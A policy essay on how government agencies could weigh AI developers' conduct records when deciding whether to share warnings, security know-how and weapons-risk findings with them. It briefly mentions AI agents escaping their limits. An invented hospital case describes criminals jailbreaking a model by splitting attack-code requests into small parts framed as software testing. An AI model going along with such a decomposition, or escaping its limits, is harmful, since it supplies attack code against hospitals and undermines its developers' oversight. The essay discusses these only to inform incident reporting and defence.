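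California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the law defines these incidents narrowly. Deception by a model, for example, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law appears to cover almost none of the incidents the paper examines. A company that did not report such an incident may have broken no rule, but its silence still gives the agency some evidence of how forthcoming it is.

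A company that accepts a use limit (a condition on what it may do with shared information) is making a promise, so its broken commitments help to predict whether it will respect the limit. The most useful evidence is how the company has treated similar promises, such as confidentiality agreements. Other broken promises may be weak evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that keeps a pledge to pause could lose its place in the market, but it gives up very little by keeping a jailbreak method out of general training. It also matters whether the company changed its policy openly or ignored it in secret.

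A developer's harmful products are weak evidence about whether it can keep information secret, because a company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may still have an excellent security team. But how the company handled the harm may show whether it acts on warnings. If it ignored months of user complaints, it may well ignore a warning from the NSA too. If it fixed the product within a week of learning about the danger, that is mildly reassuring.

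Political and contractual disputes with the government are not in themselves misconduct. A company that refuses a contract, sues an agency or lobbies against a bill is exercising ordinary legal rights, and the government is a poor judge of a dispute it is part of. A company in such a dispute can still do better on safety than its competitors. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic came first in an independent safety ranking soon after the Pentagon banned it over disagreements about AI safety. A company may also behave badly during a dispute, for instance by publishing a confidential document or abandoning a signed contract. Officials should record that conduct just as they would if there had been no dispute.

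### What the published ratings measure

Several groups have scored AI companies, and their work can save an official some time. But none set out to measure whether a company can be trusted with government information.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed a set of eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its publications showed it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time.

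The scores for protecting model weights, which seem the most relevant to anyone worried about leaks, were much lower. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and may have had security reasons for saying little about how they guard their weights. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own. An agency could learn more by asking a company to show its security arrangements in private.

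The study also excluded press reports, leaked documents and outside analysis. The researchers thought this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. But it means a company could suffer a serious breach, lie about it and lose no points. The study mainly measures how well companies document that they have kept their promises, and its evidence is now two years old.

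*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises in 12 safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer will identify and manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

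These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades more experience. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise a good deal more than they do.

The grades are based on what a company has written, and it may do more or less than its framework promises, but some of the details are still useful to an agency. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Before sending a sensitive warning to a company with scores like these, an agency should find out who there would be responsible for it.

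Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major decisions. Promises worded this way are hard to break, so a company that makes precise promises can have a worse record of broken commitments than one that never promised anything definite. California law may make this worse, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

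The newest independent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public material and a survey of the companies. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

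Anthropic got a C+ overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Those three and Alibaba had not answered the survey, NDTV reported, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral, which releases open-weight models, objected that the method did not suit its approach.

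The index covers far more kinds of conduct than the other two studies, but this breadth makes its overall grade harder to use. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work, and it advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. An intelligence agency may reasonably see neither as a reason to withhold a warning. The domain grades are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's summary shows that grades for governance and accountability ranged from B to F, with four of the nine companies failing. Grades also go out of date quickly. Between the December 2025 edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

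None of the three ratings has a category for how well a company keeps other people's secrets or how quickly it reports problems to the authorities. An official can use the ratings to decide what to ask, but will have to get most of the answers from the company, other agencies and people who have dealt with the company.

### The White House accord

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them and open to public checking. The White House accord of September 2026 mostly fails to be precise or open to public checking. It calls for internal controls, outside audits, board oversight and an internal team to check that the controls work.

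An official scoring compliance with the accord by yes-or-no indicators could easily check whether a company has a board committee and has hired an auditor. Checking for the "robust" controls the accord calls for would be harder, because it does not define the word. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and it leaves standards to later meetings among the companies, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that it does not specify who will choose the auditors either. A company could therefore get credit for an audit by hiring a friendly firm to do a narrow review.

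The most relevant clause is also ambiguous. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the companies' promise of controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a strict reading, a single escape by an AI agent breaks this promise, but a looser reading requires only serious controls, even if they sometimes fail. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of this kind before they signed, as Mascellino noted, so they can hardly have thought their controls were perfect.

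The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding", so signing it is weak evidence of good conduct. The companies have since accepted deadlines for audits and board reviews. These are more useful because an official will be able to see who met them.

### Why open companies can look worse

The main flaw in any conduct record is that it contains only what someone has discovered and disclosed. Suppose AI agents escape their limits 20 times in a year at each of two developers. The first monitors its agents closely and reports 16 of the escapes, while the second reports four. Anyone who only counts reports will conclude that the second developer is four times as safe.

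Criminologists call the offenses missing from official statistics the "dark figure" of crime, and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to AI incidents. Even a company that looks for its incidents may miss some. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents, and its monitoring does not cover all of its internal use, so its published figures are a known undercount. A company that searches less thoroughly may be missing more.

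Companies also have commercial reasons to say little about risk, because reports of a model's risks may bring lawsuits, while good results on capability tests help to sell it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, gave them an average of 32% for disclosure about risks. Only four of 13 companies both tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

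Ratings based on what companies publish favor open companies, while news coverage may make the same companies look reckless. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a company gained points by publishing more about its safety work. Neither ratings nor news coverage measures how often a company's agents escape.

The most important correction is to count delay and concealment separately from the number of incidents. Delay is the time between when the company's staff learned of an incident and when the authorities did. An agency could compare every company's delays with California's limits of 15 days and 24 hours, even for incidents the law does not cover. Concealment means the company knew of an incident and decided not to report it, or gave a false account of it. A company that never noticed the incident has a monitoring problem instead, and the agency will usually need internal logs or witnesses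 to tell the difference.

An agency can also estimate how many incidents a company leaves out by checking its reports against incidents that outsiders found independently. Suppose outsiders found five escapes at each of the two developers. The first developer had reported 16 escapes in total, including four of the five that outsiders found. This suggests that it reports about 80% of its escapes, so the true number is probably about 20 (16 × 5 ÷ 4). The second had reported four in total, including only one of its five, or 20%, so its true number is probably also about 20 (4 × 5 ÷ 1). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

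With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It will also tend to make companies look more forthcoming than they are, since outsiders are most likely to notice conspicuous incidents, which companies are more willing to report because they expect them to become public anyway. But even a crude comparison would show that the second developer's short list of incidents is no reason for confidence.

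Government testing can also supply a denominator, which company reports usually lack. Ten escapes in 100 tests are much more worrying than ten in 100,000. *Deviant Machines* treats a report by AISI as different in kind from company disclosures because a government body wrote it and it includes a denominator. If AISI or CAISI ran the same tests on every developer's models, officials could compare the results without relying on the companies' candor. But they would learn only how the models behave in tests, not whether the companies are honest.

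Companies will disclose more if disclosure does them less harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested that safe harbors could help. They also supported giving different audiences different levels of detail, so that a trusted technical body might see information withheld from the public. A formal safe harbor may require legislation, but an agency could adopt a modest version by not counting promptly reported incidents against a company when judging its record.

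Some companies would exploit that rule. One could report dozens of trivial near-misses to improve its average reporting time, so the agency should assess serious incidents separately. Prompt reporting also shouldn't excuse a failure that keeps happening. A company that has left the same server open five times can't keep information confidential, even if it reported every incident honestly.

### The test of present responsibility

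US procurement officials have long had to decide how to treat firms with bad records. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, agencies may award contracts only to responsible contractors. An official may debar a firm, excluding it from new federal contracts for a set period, but only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment", so the decision depends on whether the firm is responsible now.

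The official first needs a cause, such as a conviction for fraud, a serious breach of contract or a knowing failure to disclose certain crimes in time. Without a conviction or civil judgment, the evidence must show that the cause more likely than not exists. A cause is not enough on its own, so the official should also consider how serious the conduct was and the 17 factors listed in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-1 General* (2026). Many of these concern whether, after the misconduct, the firm reported promptly, investigated, cooperated, paid for the harm, disciplined the people responsible and improved its controls. Others concern any pattern of wrongdoing, how far it spread and how senior the people involved were.

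The age of the misconduct matters, although none of the factors is called recency. One factor is whether the firm has had enough time to remove the circumstances that led to the misconduct. Debarment should generally last no more than three years, and an official cannot extend it solely because of the facts that originally justified it. A firm can ask for an earlier end, for example after a genuine change of management. An agency that judges AI developers could adopt the three-year limit so that one old leak does not count against a company forever.

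Some further invented facts about the developer in the hospital case show how the test might work. Its engineers noticed the break-in within a day, but a vice president decided to say nothing until after a product launch. Seven weeks later, the victim told officials. The company then gave investigators its logs, paid the victim's costs and adopted a rule that staff must report any escape to the government within 72 hours. It has since reported one near-miss on time. The vice president moved to another post, and the chief executive called the affair a paperwork problem in an interview. Two years earlier, a contractor had leaked some of the company's documents, and the company told the authorities within two days and restricted contractors' access. Last year it lost a military contract because it would not drop a limit on surveillance.

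| Factor | Invented facts | Effect on the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Timely report | The victim told officials after seven weeks | Strongly against |
| Investigation and cooperation | Logs handed over, but only after exposure | Somewhat in favor |
| Payment for harm | Victim's costs paid | In favor |
| Discipline | Vice president moved, not dismissed | Somewhat against |
| New controls | 72-hour rule, with one timely report so far | In favor, on thin evidence |
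| Time to fix the causes | About ten weeks since exposure | Too early to tell |
| Management's attitude | Chief executive calls it a paperwork problem | Against |
| Pattern of wrongdoing | One known concealment; earlier leak reported within two days | Somewhat in favor |
| Seniority and spread | A vice president decided; no sign that others hid incidents | Mixed |

The lost military contract is not in the table because it bears on none of these factors. The rest of the record is mixed on the official's four questions. The company seems able to keep a secret, since its one known leak was small and it closed the gap. It has repaired problems once they became public, so it would probably fix the jailbreak. Nothing suggests that it would use the warning for anything except safety. But it hid a serious incident for commercial reasons, and its chief executive still plays the matter down, so the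 NSA should not rely on the company's account of what it does with the warning. The agency could send the warning and then run its own test of the model.

A procurement official might reach a similar result through an administrative agreement, in which the firm accepts conditions and the government resolves the case without debarring it. Counting incidents would have been less helpful, because the earlier of the company's two incidents, if anything, reflects well on it.

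The procurement test is only an analogy. When the government revised the rules in January 2025, it declined to extend them even to "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside normal procurement law, according to *FAR Council Issues Long Awaited Final Rule*. A confidential warning is even less like a procurement contract. The procedure is also too slow for an emergency. A firm facing debarment gets written notice and 30 days to respond, and once a cause for debarment exists, the firm has to prove that it is responsible. If the NSA waited for that proof, the delay would harm patients.

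Agencies can avoid many of these problems by judging developers before there is a warning to share. An agency could write a short assessment of each major developer, show the developer as much of it as secrecy allows, invite corrections and update it after each incident. An official with an urgent warning would then have a recent judgment to work from and be less likely to be swayed by that week's news.

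The procurement rules also show how unrelated policies can enter a test of responsibility. In April 2026, officials issued model text that lets agencies suspend or debar contractors that violate a new clause on diversity programs, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FAR Overhaul Continues* (2026). Whatever the merits of that policy, it has nothing to do with keeping secrets. The rules also let officials debar a firm for any other sufficiently serious cause that affects its responsibility, and consider any other factor that seems appropriate. An agency that wanted to keep political quarrels out of its decisions about sharing could omit these open-ended provisions and publish a closed list of relevant conduct. Sometimes a company would misbehave in a way the list didn't cover, and the agency would have to amend the list before holding that conduct against the company.

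## Deciding item by item

The developer in the hospital case can probably keep a secret and fix a jailbreak, but officials cannot rely on its word. The warning about the hospitals needs a recipient that can repair a flaw within days, while a classified study of how a terrorist group tried to grow a pathogen would need one that can keep a secret for decades. The NSA could therefore reasonably send this developer the warning and withhold the study.

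An official who works from a list of approved companies cannot decide item by item. The official might send a listed developer a study that few people in any company need to read, but would withhold even routine advice on separating networks from an unlisted one, though that advice would do almost no harm in anyone's hands.

Governments have shared safety information with recipients they trusted far less than they would trust a careless company. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.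 American officials had to judge what the Soviet government could do with the designs, but they did not have to think well of it.

An agency may hold thousands of relevant reports, and officials who judge each one separately will be slow and inconsistent, and may favor companies they like. The agency can avoid most of these problems by sorting its information into categories beforehand, setting a default for each, and asking officials to explain in writing any departure from the default.

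### Six kinds of information

A warning of a present danger tells a developer about an attack or a flaw that is already causing harm or soon will. The warning can prevent a great deal of harm, but it is useful for only a few days or weeks. A leak in that time could alert the attackers, but one a month later does little damage unless it exposes the source.

Protective know-how, such as how to guard a data center, vet staff and notice an intruder, stays useful for years. General advice is safe to share, but specific advice is riskier. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that an attacker who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it. An agency can therefore share security principles more freely than the exact signs its own systems detect.

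Findings about the developer's own model include jailbreaks, dangerous abilities and unexpected behavior. The developer is usually the only one who can fix the model, and it may have no other way to learn of the problem. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a test of OpenAI's models, stopped the related tests and shared the details with the company. But a detailed finding could also help a developer strengthen a dangerous ability or train the model to pass the test.

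The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) puts a model's specific weaknesses in its most restricted tier, which even trusted outside researchers should not normally see. The developer is among the few who should. Others may learn more once the developer has patched the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. The case for telling the developer is weaker if it has published the model's weights, because a patch does not reach copies people have already downloaded.

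Intelligence on hostile actors helps a developer find their accounts and design better safeguards. But a company can do damage by leaking the intelligence and exposing its source, or by acting on it too fast. If it immediately closes every suspect account, the hostile actors will know that someone is watching, and the agency that shared the intelligence may lose track of them. Some of the account holders may also be innocent.

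Details of dangerous weapons or attacks help a developer decide what its model must refuse to explain. They are also the most harmful to leak, partly because the damage is so hard to undo. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, while it may be impossible to make a vaccine for a virus. An AI company could also leak such details by letting them into its training data, since the model might later repeat them to a user. Hersman notes that nonproliferation and export control laws prohibit governments and companies from sharing information that could help spread sensitive weapons knowledge, so an official may have no choice.

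Even weapons information varies in how dangerous it is to share. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five levels for data from which an AI system could learn about pathogens. Level 1 includes data on the general patterns of viral genomes and proteins. Level 3 covers data on what makes viruses that may infect humans more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat. Level 4 covers data on how variants of likely pandemic viruses could become worse than the known natural strains. The example data types are preliminary, but an agency could grade its own files similarly and discuss the lower levels with more companies.

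A government agency that tests several companies' models learns where each is weak. Telling one company about a competitor's weaknesses can help it fix similar flaws in its own models. But the company could also use the information to win customers or plan its next product, and the competitor might then stop cooperating with the agency. A clean safety record offers little protection against this, because well-behaved companies want to beat their rivals too.

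Companies can exchange some of this themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. An agency can often get most of the benefit of sharing a jailbreak by describing it without naming the model it came from. Hersman's proposed fusion center would similarly pool anonymized data from several companies, so that they would not have to give it to each other.

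### Two schemes that sort information by risk

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. For each item that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it might contain sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance research on AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the item by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the international network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

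Thurnherr calls the resulting tiers "No Brainers", the "Gray Area" and "High Trust". The No Brainers include definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluations and risk management, and software for running tests. The Gray Area contains detailed evaluation methods, forecasts of future models' capabilities, and results that the institutes share after a model's release. The High Trust tier contains reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers, test results before a model's release, and proprietary information such as model weights.

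The No Brainers apply to companies almost unchanged. An agency can give its incident definitions to a developer with a terrible record, and has a particular reason to do so, because a company that does not know what counts as an incident will report incidents badly.

The High Trust tier carries over much less well, because it mostly protects developers' secrets from outsiders. Test results for an unreleased model are highly sensitive if the agency sends them to a foreign institute, but the company that built the model would learn little from them that it could not find out for itself. If the agency sent them to a competitor, they would be as sensitive as Thurnherr thinks. Detailed evaluation methods are riskier to give to a developer than to a foreign institute, because the developer could train its model on the test.

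A yes to either of Thurnherr's questions also keeps an item out of the network, however much good sharing it would do. A warning that thieves are copying a model's weights would almost certainly contain sensitive information, and so would be excluded. The scheme, which Thurnherr presents as provisional, suits institutes that mainly exchange research and standards. But an agency with an urgent warning has to weigh the benefit of sharing it against the risk.

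Bucknall and colleagues study the harder case of hostile states, with the United States and China as their main example. They consider four dangers of joint work on AI safety: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They judge two areas less difficult than the others: research on verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and common protocols, including incident definitions and standards for protecting model weights. Joint infrastructure and evaluation methods carry more risk. Evaluators use special techniques to draw out a model's full capabilities, and a rival could use them to improve its own models.

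These judgments support a rough inference about companies. If American officials could safely discuss an item with Chinese government scientists, they can probably give it to an American developer that reports its incidents late. The developer has less reason to harm the country, and American courts can punish it. But many items that are too risky to share with a hostile state may still be suitable for a careless company.

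Some of the dangers also change. The government risks favoring one company over its competitors rather than helping a rival state. The risk of a backdoor mostly disappears when an agency only sends a document, but it returns if the developer's staff work inside the government's testing systems. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the specific benefits of cooperation to later research, so their paper can help an official compare the risks of two items but not decide whether either risk is worth taking.

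### An illustrative rule

A simple inequality brings the benefits in. It is only an illustration, and no agency is known to use it. An official should share an item if

*aB* > *lH* + *C*

Here *a* is the chance that the recipient acts on the item, *B* is the harm this would prevent, *l* is the added chance of a leak or misuse, and *H* is the harm that would result. *C* is the harm from weakening developers' incentives to behave well, which depends on how the government deals with them over time.

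Suppose for now that *C* is zero and that the chance of a leak or misuse is 5%. The other numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

The first item is a warning that hackers are inside the developer's network and trying to copy a model's weights. The developer has a 60% chance of acting on it, which would prevent 100 units of harm, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 100 = 60. The warning has a 5% chance of leaking, which would cause 50 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Sharing the warning therefore has an expected net benefit of 57.5 units.

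The agency also has a full report, with technical details, on how the model's answers could help someone build a weapon. Sharing it has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 40 = 12 and an expected harm of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, for a net loss of 38. A reduced version lists the subjects the model should refuse to discuss but omits the technical details. It would prevent somewhat less harm, but a leak would be far less serious. Sharing this version has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 and an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, for a net gain of 5.

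If *C* is zero, sharing breaks even when *l* equals *aB* ÷ *H*. For the theft warning, that is 60 ÷ 50, or 120%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the warning is always worth sending. The full report breaks even at 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%, and the reduced version at 7.5 ÷ 50, or 15%.

| Item | *a* | *B* | *H* | Net gain if *l* is 5% | Not worth sharing if *l* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft warning | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | +57.5 | Never |
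| Full weapons-risk report | 0.3 | 40 | 1,000 | −38 | 1.2% |
| Reduced version | 0.3 | 25 | 50 | +5 | 15% |

### When the record matters

If the numbers are roughly right, the official can send the theft warning without studying the developer's history of leaks. The expected benefit of 60 is greater than the harm of 50, so even a company certain to leak the warning should receive it.

The history of leaks also matters little for the full report, but for the opposite reason. Before sharing it, an official would have to be confident that the chance of a leak was below 1.2%, and a few years without a known leak cannot show that. Even a company that met this standard should usually get the reduced version, because the full report is the better choice only if the chance of a leak is below about 0.5%. Below that level, the extra benefit of 4.5 units (12 − 7.5) outweighs the expected extra harm,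 which is 950 units multiplied by the chance of a leak.

A company's conduct record matters most when officials are deciding whether to share the reduced version. An official may well be able to tell a company with a 5% chance of leaking from one with a 30% chance, perhaps because the second has lost confidential documents twice in three years and never explained how. The official should then share the reduced version only with the first company.

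A developer's record also affects how likely it seems to act on the information. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the theft warning is worth sending as long as the developer has more than a 2.5% chance of acting on it. For the reduced version, that chance must be more than 10%. The full report is not worth sending even if the developer is certain to act, because the expected harm would be 50 and the benefit only 40. A government might therefore withhold the reduced version from a company that has ignored several earlier warnings, but it should still send the theft warning.

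Weaker incentives can change some of these decisions. If rewarding a badly behaved developer does 10 units of harm, the reduced version is no longer worth sharing, but the theft warning still has a net benefit of 47.5 units. Anyone who wants to withhold the warning to encourage better behavior would have to argue that sharing it would weaken incentives enough to do more than 57.5 units of harm, which is over half the harm the theft would do.

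The "never" in the table applies only to a warning whose leak would cause modest harm. If a leak would expose the informant behind the warning, *H* might be 500 instead of 50. Sharing the warning would still gain 35 at a 5% chance of a leak, but it would stop being worthwhile above 12%, so the developer's record would matter. The agency should first try to remove whatever points to the informant.

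People who think a government must not leave patients at risk in order to discipline a company will want to ignore *C*, whatever its size, when calculating whether to share an urgent warning.

### How little anyone knows about the numbers

The best evidence concerns whether recipients act on the information, and most of it comes from ordinary cybersecurity. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent organizations 1,754 warnings about internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to exploit. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* reports that later scans indicated the owners had fixed, protected or disconnected the device in 852 cases, or 49%. Some would have done so anyway, so the effect of the warnings was probably smaller.

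Researchers who send out warnings in bulk do worse, and only about 20 to 30% of their notices about website flaws lead to a response or a fix. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) summarize the earlier studies behind this figure in *Behind the Curtain*. To find out why the rate is so low, they interviewed staff at 24 web hosting companies and agencies in 11 countries. Most of the companies handled such notices routinely, but they often left the flaws alone because they thought their customers were responsible for fixing them. Low fees and the large number of sites hacked every day gave the companies little reason to do more.

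Many warnings also never reach anyone. In a 2016 experiment by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, only 5.8% of 35,832 reports were successfully received, but once the owner of a vulnerable site had read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. An agency can avoid most delivery failures by keeping a named contact at each frontier developer, but it can't as easily ensure that the developer acts on a warning.

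AI developers may be much more responsive when the flaw is in their own product. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combination got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day. But this is one case, which OpenAI chose to publicize, and OpenAI had volunteered for the testing. A developer that hides its incidents might be slower. Values of *a* from 0.2 to nearly 1 are defensible, depending on the company and the item.

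Officials have even less evidence for estimating *l*, since no agency appears to have published how often AI developers leak or misuse the information it gives them. The chance also grows with the number of recipients. If six developers each have an independent 5% chance of leaking an item, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. The agency should also count only the risk that sharing adds. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that disclosure does less harm if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or could not use it. Similarly, *B* is smaller for a developer that would soon have found the flaw itself.

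Estimates of *B* and *H* are least reliable for weapons. Testing how much AI helps people with dangerous biology may break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that much of the relevant data is classified and says the size of the biological and chemical risks is substantially uncertain. An intelligence agency can see some of the classified data, but its estimates may still be wrong by a factor of ten.

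There is slightly better evidence that a reduced version can be useful. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Anthropic's models. It then gave the company a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could receive, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. On hundreds of artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. In real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, though a further check that reviewed several conversations together cleared them. Nobody knows how much harm the filter has prevented.

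An official can still use the rule by trying pessimistic numbers. Suppose the developer has only a 20% chance of acting on the theft warning and a 30% chance of leaking it. The expected benefit falls to 20 and the expected harm rises to 15, so the warning is still worth sending. The full report remains a bad idea unless the harm from a leak is less than 240 units, about a quarter of the original guess. The decision about the reduced version is much more sensitive to the estimates. Its gain disappears if the chance of acting falls from 30% to 20% and the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 10%. An official with little time should therefore send the theft warning at once and use that time to examine the developer's record before deciding about the reduced version.

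## Sharing threat intelligence and warnings

Once the NSA has decided to warn the developer about the attacks on hospitals, it has to turn a classified report into something an engineer can use. US intelligence agencies already have procedures for this, although they were written mostly with terrorists and kidnappers in mind. A company's conduct plays almost no part in these procedures unless the company needs to see classified information, in which case the law requires a record of integrity.

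### From an informant's report to a warning

Suppose the NSA's lead comes from an informant in the criminal group's chat channel (these details are also invented). The informant reports that members get attack code from the model by splitting the job into small parts and describing it as routine software testing. Analysts can try this on the model within an hour. If it works, they know the flaw is real, but they still need other evidence that the group is exploiting it, such as code recovered from a hospital.

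The developer's engineers will want to know how sure the analysts are. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has a checklist for companies that report attacks on AI systems to the government, and an agency could use the same checklist when it warns a developer. Under the checklist, a company should state whether it has confirmed the malicious activity or only suspects it, and whether it learned of the activity directly. It should also include the attacker's prompt and the response that shows the attack worked. An engineer trying to fix the jailbreak would need the prompt and response more than anything else in the NSA's file.

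The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has set deadlines for answering requests for less sensitive versions of reports. Under its 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, an agency should generally answer a routine request within seven days. It has at most 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure, such as hospitals.

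A "tear line" is a less sensitive version of an intelligence report. Officials also use the term for the point in the report where that version begins. The NSA may leave out anything that identifies the informant, along with operational details, counterintelligence information and material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions. What remains must agree with the original report, so the agency can't exaggerate the danger to get the developer's attention.

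In the developer's version, the NSA might say only that criminals are using the model to write code for attacks on hospital networks, that they split the task into small parts and describe it as software testing, and that the method worked when government testers tried it on Monday. The NSA could attach prompts that its own testers wrote, because the group's exact wording may have appeared only in the chat channel. It would also leave out the group's name and the date the method first came up in the channel, since the criminals could use either to work out who talked.

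If the NSA sends the warning before it has evaluated the informant's report, it must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined". It must also tell recipients if it later changes its assessment of the source.

ODNI requires an unclassified tear line for any unevaluated threat report that identifies a specific US target or a method of attack. The NSA would therefore probably have to write one about the hospitals even if it never told the developer. Warning the developer would then take little extra effort, because most of the writing would already be done.

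The agency still has to choose who receives the warning. The hospitals and the developer both need it, and so do other developers if the method works on their models. The vice president who hid the earlier break-in has moved to another post, but the NSA still has reason to address the warning to two people at the company, so that no single manager can withhold it. These could be the head of security and a senior engineer who works on the model's safeguards.

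If another agency, such as the FBI, disagreed with the NSA's choice and wanted a version to give the developer, it would have to tell the NSA who would receive it and why. The NSA could refuse but would have to give its reasons. The FBI could then appeal to the head of the NSA and, if that failed, take the dispute to the director of national intelligence. The director's office (ODNI) does not list a recipient's past conduct as a ground for refusal, but does not rule it out. An official who wanted to withhold the warning because of the concealed break-in would have to defend that reason to another agency.

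### Marking the warning

An unclassified warning can still do harm if it spreads, so the sender usually labels it. The most common labels come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. CISA adopted the current version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. TLP has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

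| Label | Who may see the information | Effect in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Two people at the company know the method but cannot brief the team that would fix the model |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | The security and safeguards teams can work on the flaw together |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | The developer can also tell organizations that buy security services from it |
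| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Competing developers and security firms can learn the method |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The attackers can read it |

AMBER+STRICT suits the hospital warning best. The NSA could send a GREEN version to other developers once this developer has fixed the flaw, or earlier if the same method works on their models.

The labels mainly govern who may see information. FIRST did not design them to cover licensing terms, encryption or handling rules. A developer could keep an AMBER+STRICT warning inside the company and still store it on a badly protected server or use it to train a more capable model. The sender may add restrictions, which recipients must follow. For example, the NSA could allow the company to use the prompts only to fix the flaw, and forbid it from closing the attackers' accounts before Friday. But FIRST sets no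 penalty for ignoring a label or an added restriction. A careless company's main reason to comply is that it may want more warnings.

The sender is also responsible for making sure that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. An agency can hardly claim to have met that responsibility if it knows that a company has repeatedly lost confidential documents and never fixed the cause. It should send such a company only information it could tolerate becoming public.

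Companies that send information back to the government face a similar uncertainty. In *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024), the White House's cyber office (ONCD) promised that agencies would follow the labels on information that companies share voluntarily, but only where this does not conflict with existing law or policy. A developer that marks the attackers' prompts RED can't be certain that they will stay with the person who receives them.

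### Delivery and follow-up

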